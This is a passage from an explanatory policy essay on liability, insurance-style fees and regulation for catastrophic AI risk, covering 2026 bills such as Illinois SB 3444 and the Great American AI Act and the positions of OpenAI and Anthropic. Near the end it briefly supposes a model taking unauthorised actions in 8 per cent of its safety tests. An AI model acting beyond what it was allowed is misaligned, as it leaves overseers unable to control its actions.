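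Politicians might also keep the fee too low. Years of low premiums had left the federal flood programme about $22 billion in debt by 2025, according to Weill and Gourevitch. Frontier developers could lobby against the fee, much as homeowners did against higher flood premiums, and argue that it would help China. If the $10 billion fee in the earlier example fell to $1 billion, halving the risk would save the developer only $500 million, no longer enough to pay for a three-month delay.

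*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state compensation can leave the public with the losses while companies keep the profits. It finds that few scholars favour fully state-funded schemes, except where the government is deeply involved in the risky activity or directly benefits from it. The problem remains without a formal backstop, because a government would probably help victims or rescue an important company anyway. Trout and colleagues argue that a promise made beforehand at least lets the government demand something in return, such as better security, more transparency or a contribution to the cost. But it has to make those demands before developers can rely on the promise.

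### What developers and legislators wanted in 2026

A private premium also depends on who can sue, and the leading developers disagreed about this in 2026. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms" that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI supported the bill, which covered the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and property damage above $1 billion. It also covered cases in which AI helped someone make a biological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

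Under such a law, a developer that was merely careless would owe nothing, so developers would have much less reason to insure against catastrophe.

By June, OpenAI was asking Congress for a law that preserved accountability for severe harms and avoided "blanket safe harbors". OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this request in one sentence and does not specify whether victims should have to prove negligence. The request might be compatible with SB 3444, whose liability shield has exceptions and so is arguably not a blanket one. OpenAI also wanted federal law to override state laws on the same frontier risks.

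In its own framework that month, Anthropic (2026) said that complying with federal safety rules should not give a developer immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption against liability. It wanted states to keep full power to legislate unless Congress passed a strong law, and ordinary claims for damages to remain available even if Congress did. This would leave insurers with more liability to cover, but Anthropic did not ask for strict liability.

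The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, made the clearest proposal for strict liability in its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures. The catastrophes it covers include any that kill at least 100 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. Victims could recover the full amount from any developer that contributed to the model, and contracts could not shift the cost to customers. A company that released an open-weight model would stay liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. But the bill does not require insurance, so a developer could still go bankrupt and leave most of its victims unpaid.

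*Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026) describes a draft bill that would have moved AI towards product liability by giving developers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. By contrast, CSIS says that Ohio's House Bill 628 would presume a developer not liable for certain harms if a licensed private body had verified its system, unless there was clear evidence of serious misconduct, such as deceiving the verifier. That would reward developers for being inspected, but it would also give their insurers less reason to look for problems the inspection had missed.

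### Rules that do not need a price

A government can order a developer to test a model, fix a fault or delay a release without putting a dollar value on the risk. Semafor reported in September that Representative Ro Khanna had called for certifying new models and creating a new federal agency. The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks the same day Trahan released her liability draft, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

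The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from June, would make large developers publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026) says developers that failed to comply would face fines and injunctions (court orders to do or stop something). CSIS gives the maximum fine as $1 million per violation per day. In the example above, releasing the new model earned about $9 million a day, so a developer with a single violation could pay the fine and still make money, but it could not avoid an injunction by paying.

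OpenAI and Anthropic both supported mandatory testing in June but differed on what should happen when a model fails. OpenAI wanted a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to evaluate the most capable models before release. The center could recommend changes but could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the center missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls OpenAI's plan "a sequence with unstated prerequisites". If the center lacked the funding to finish a test in time, the test would not protect anyone.

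Anthropic said there should ultimately be a way to block or deter dangerous releases, and listed several options, including fines, bans on new models and enforcement only through the courts. Its later draft bill was narrower. It would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). The word "imminent" matters because the government might know that a model was dangerous long before it could show that a disaster was close. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it.

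The main objection to proposals like these, which Trout also raises, is that regulators know as little as insurers do. CSIS adds that detailed federal laws have often been obsolete by the time they passed. Even a rule that doesn't mention probability depends on a judgment about it. For example, if a model takes an unauthorised action in 8 per cent of its safety tests, someone has to decide whether that rate is too high.

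Misjudging the risk affects a fee and a rule differently, though. Suppose the true yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe is 0.1 per cent, but experts put it at 0.01 per cent. A fee based on their estimate would be $1 billion, and the developer would release its model immediately, because waiting would cost $850 million and save only $500 million by halving the fee. A rule requiring three months of safety work would still delay the release. If the true chance were only 0.001 per cent, the same rule would cost the developer $850 million to prevent about $50 million of expected harm. A rule is therefore the better choice when underestimating the danger would be much worse than overestimating it, provided the required work reduces the risk.

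A government can also use rules and prices together. Weill and Gourevitch, for example, think that building codes and zoning must accompany accurate home insurance premiums. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, does not claim that insurance can fully replace regulation, but he expects insurers to help regulators by paying for better risk models and safer designs, which would make it easier to write good rules later. Until then, a regulator would have to base its rules on existing tests and change the rules as it learned which tests missed dangerous behaviour.
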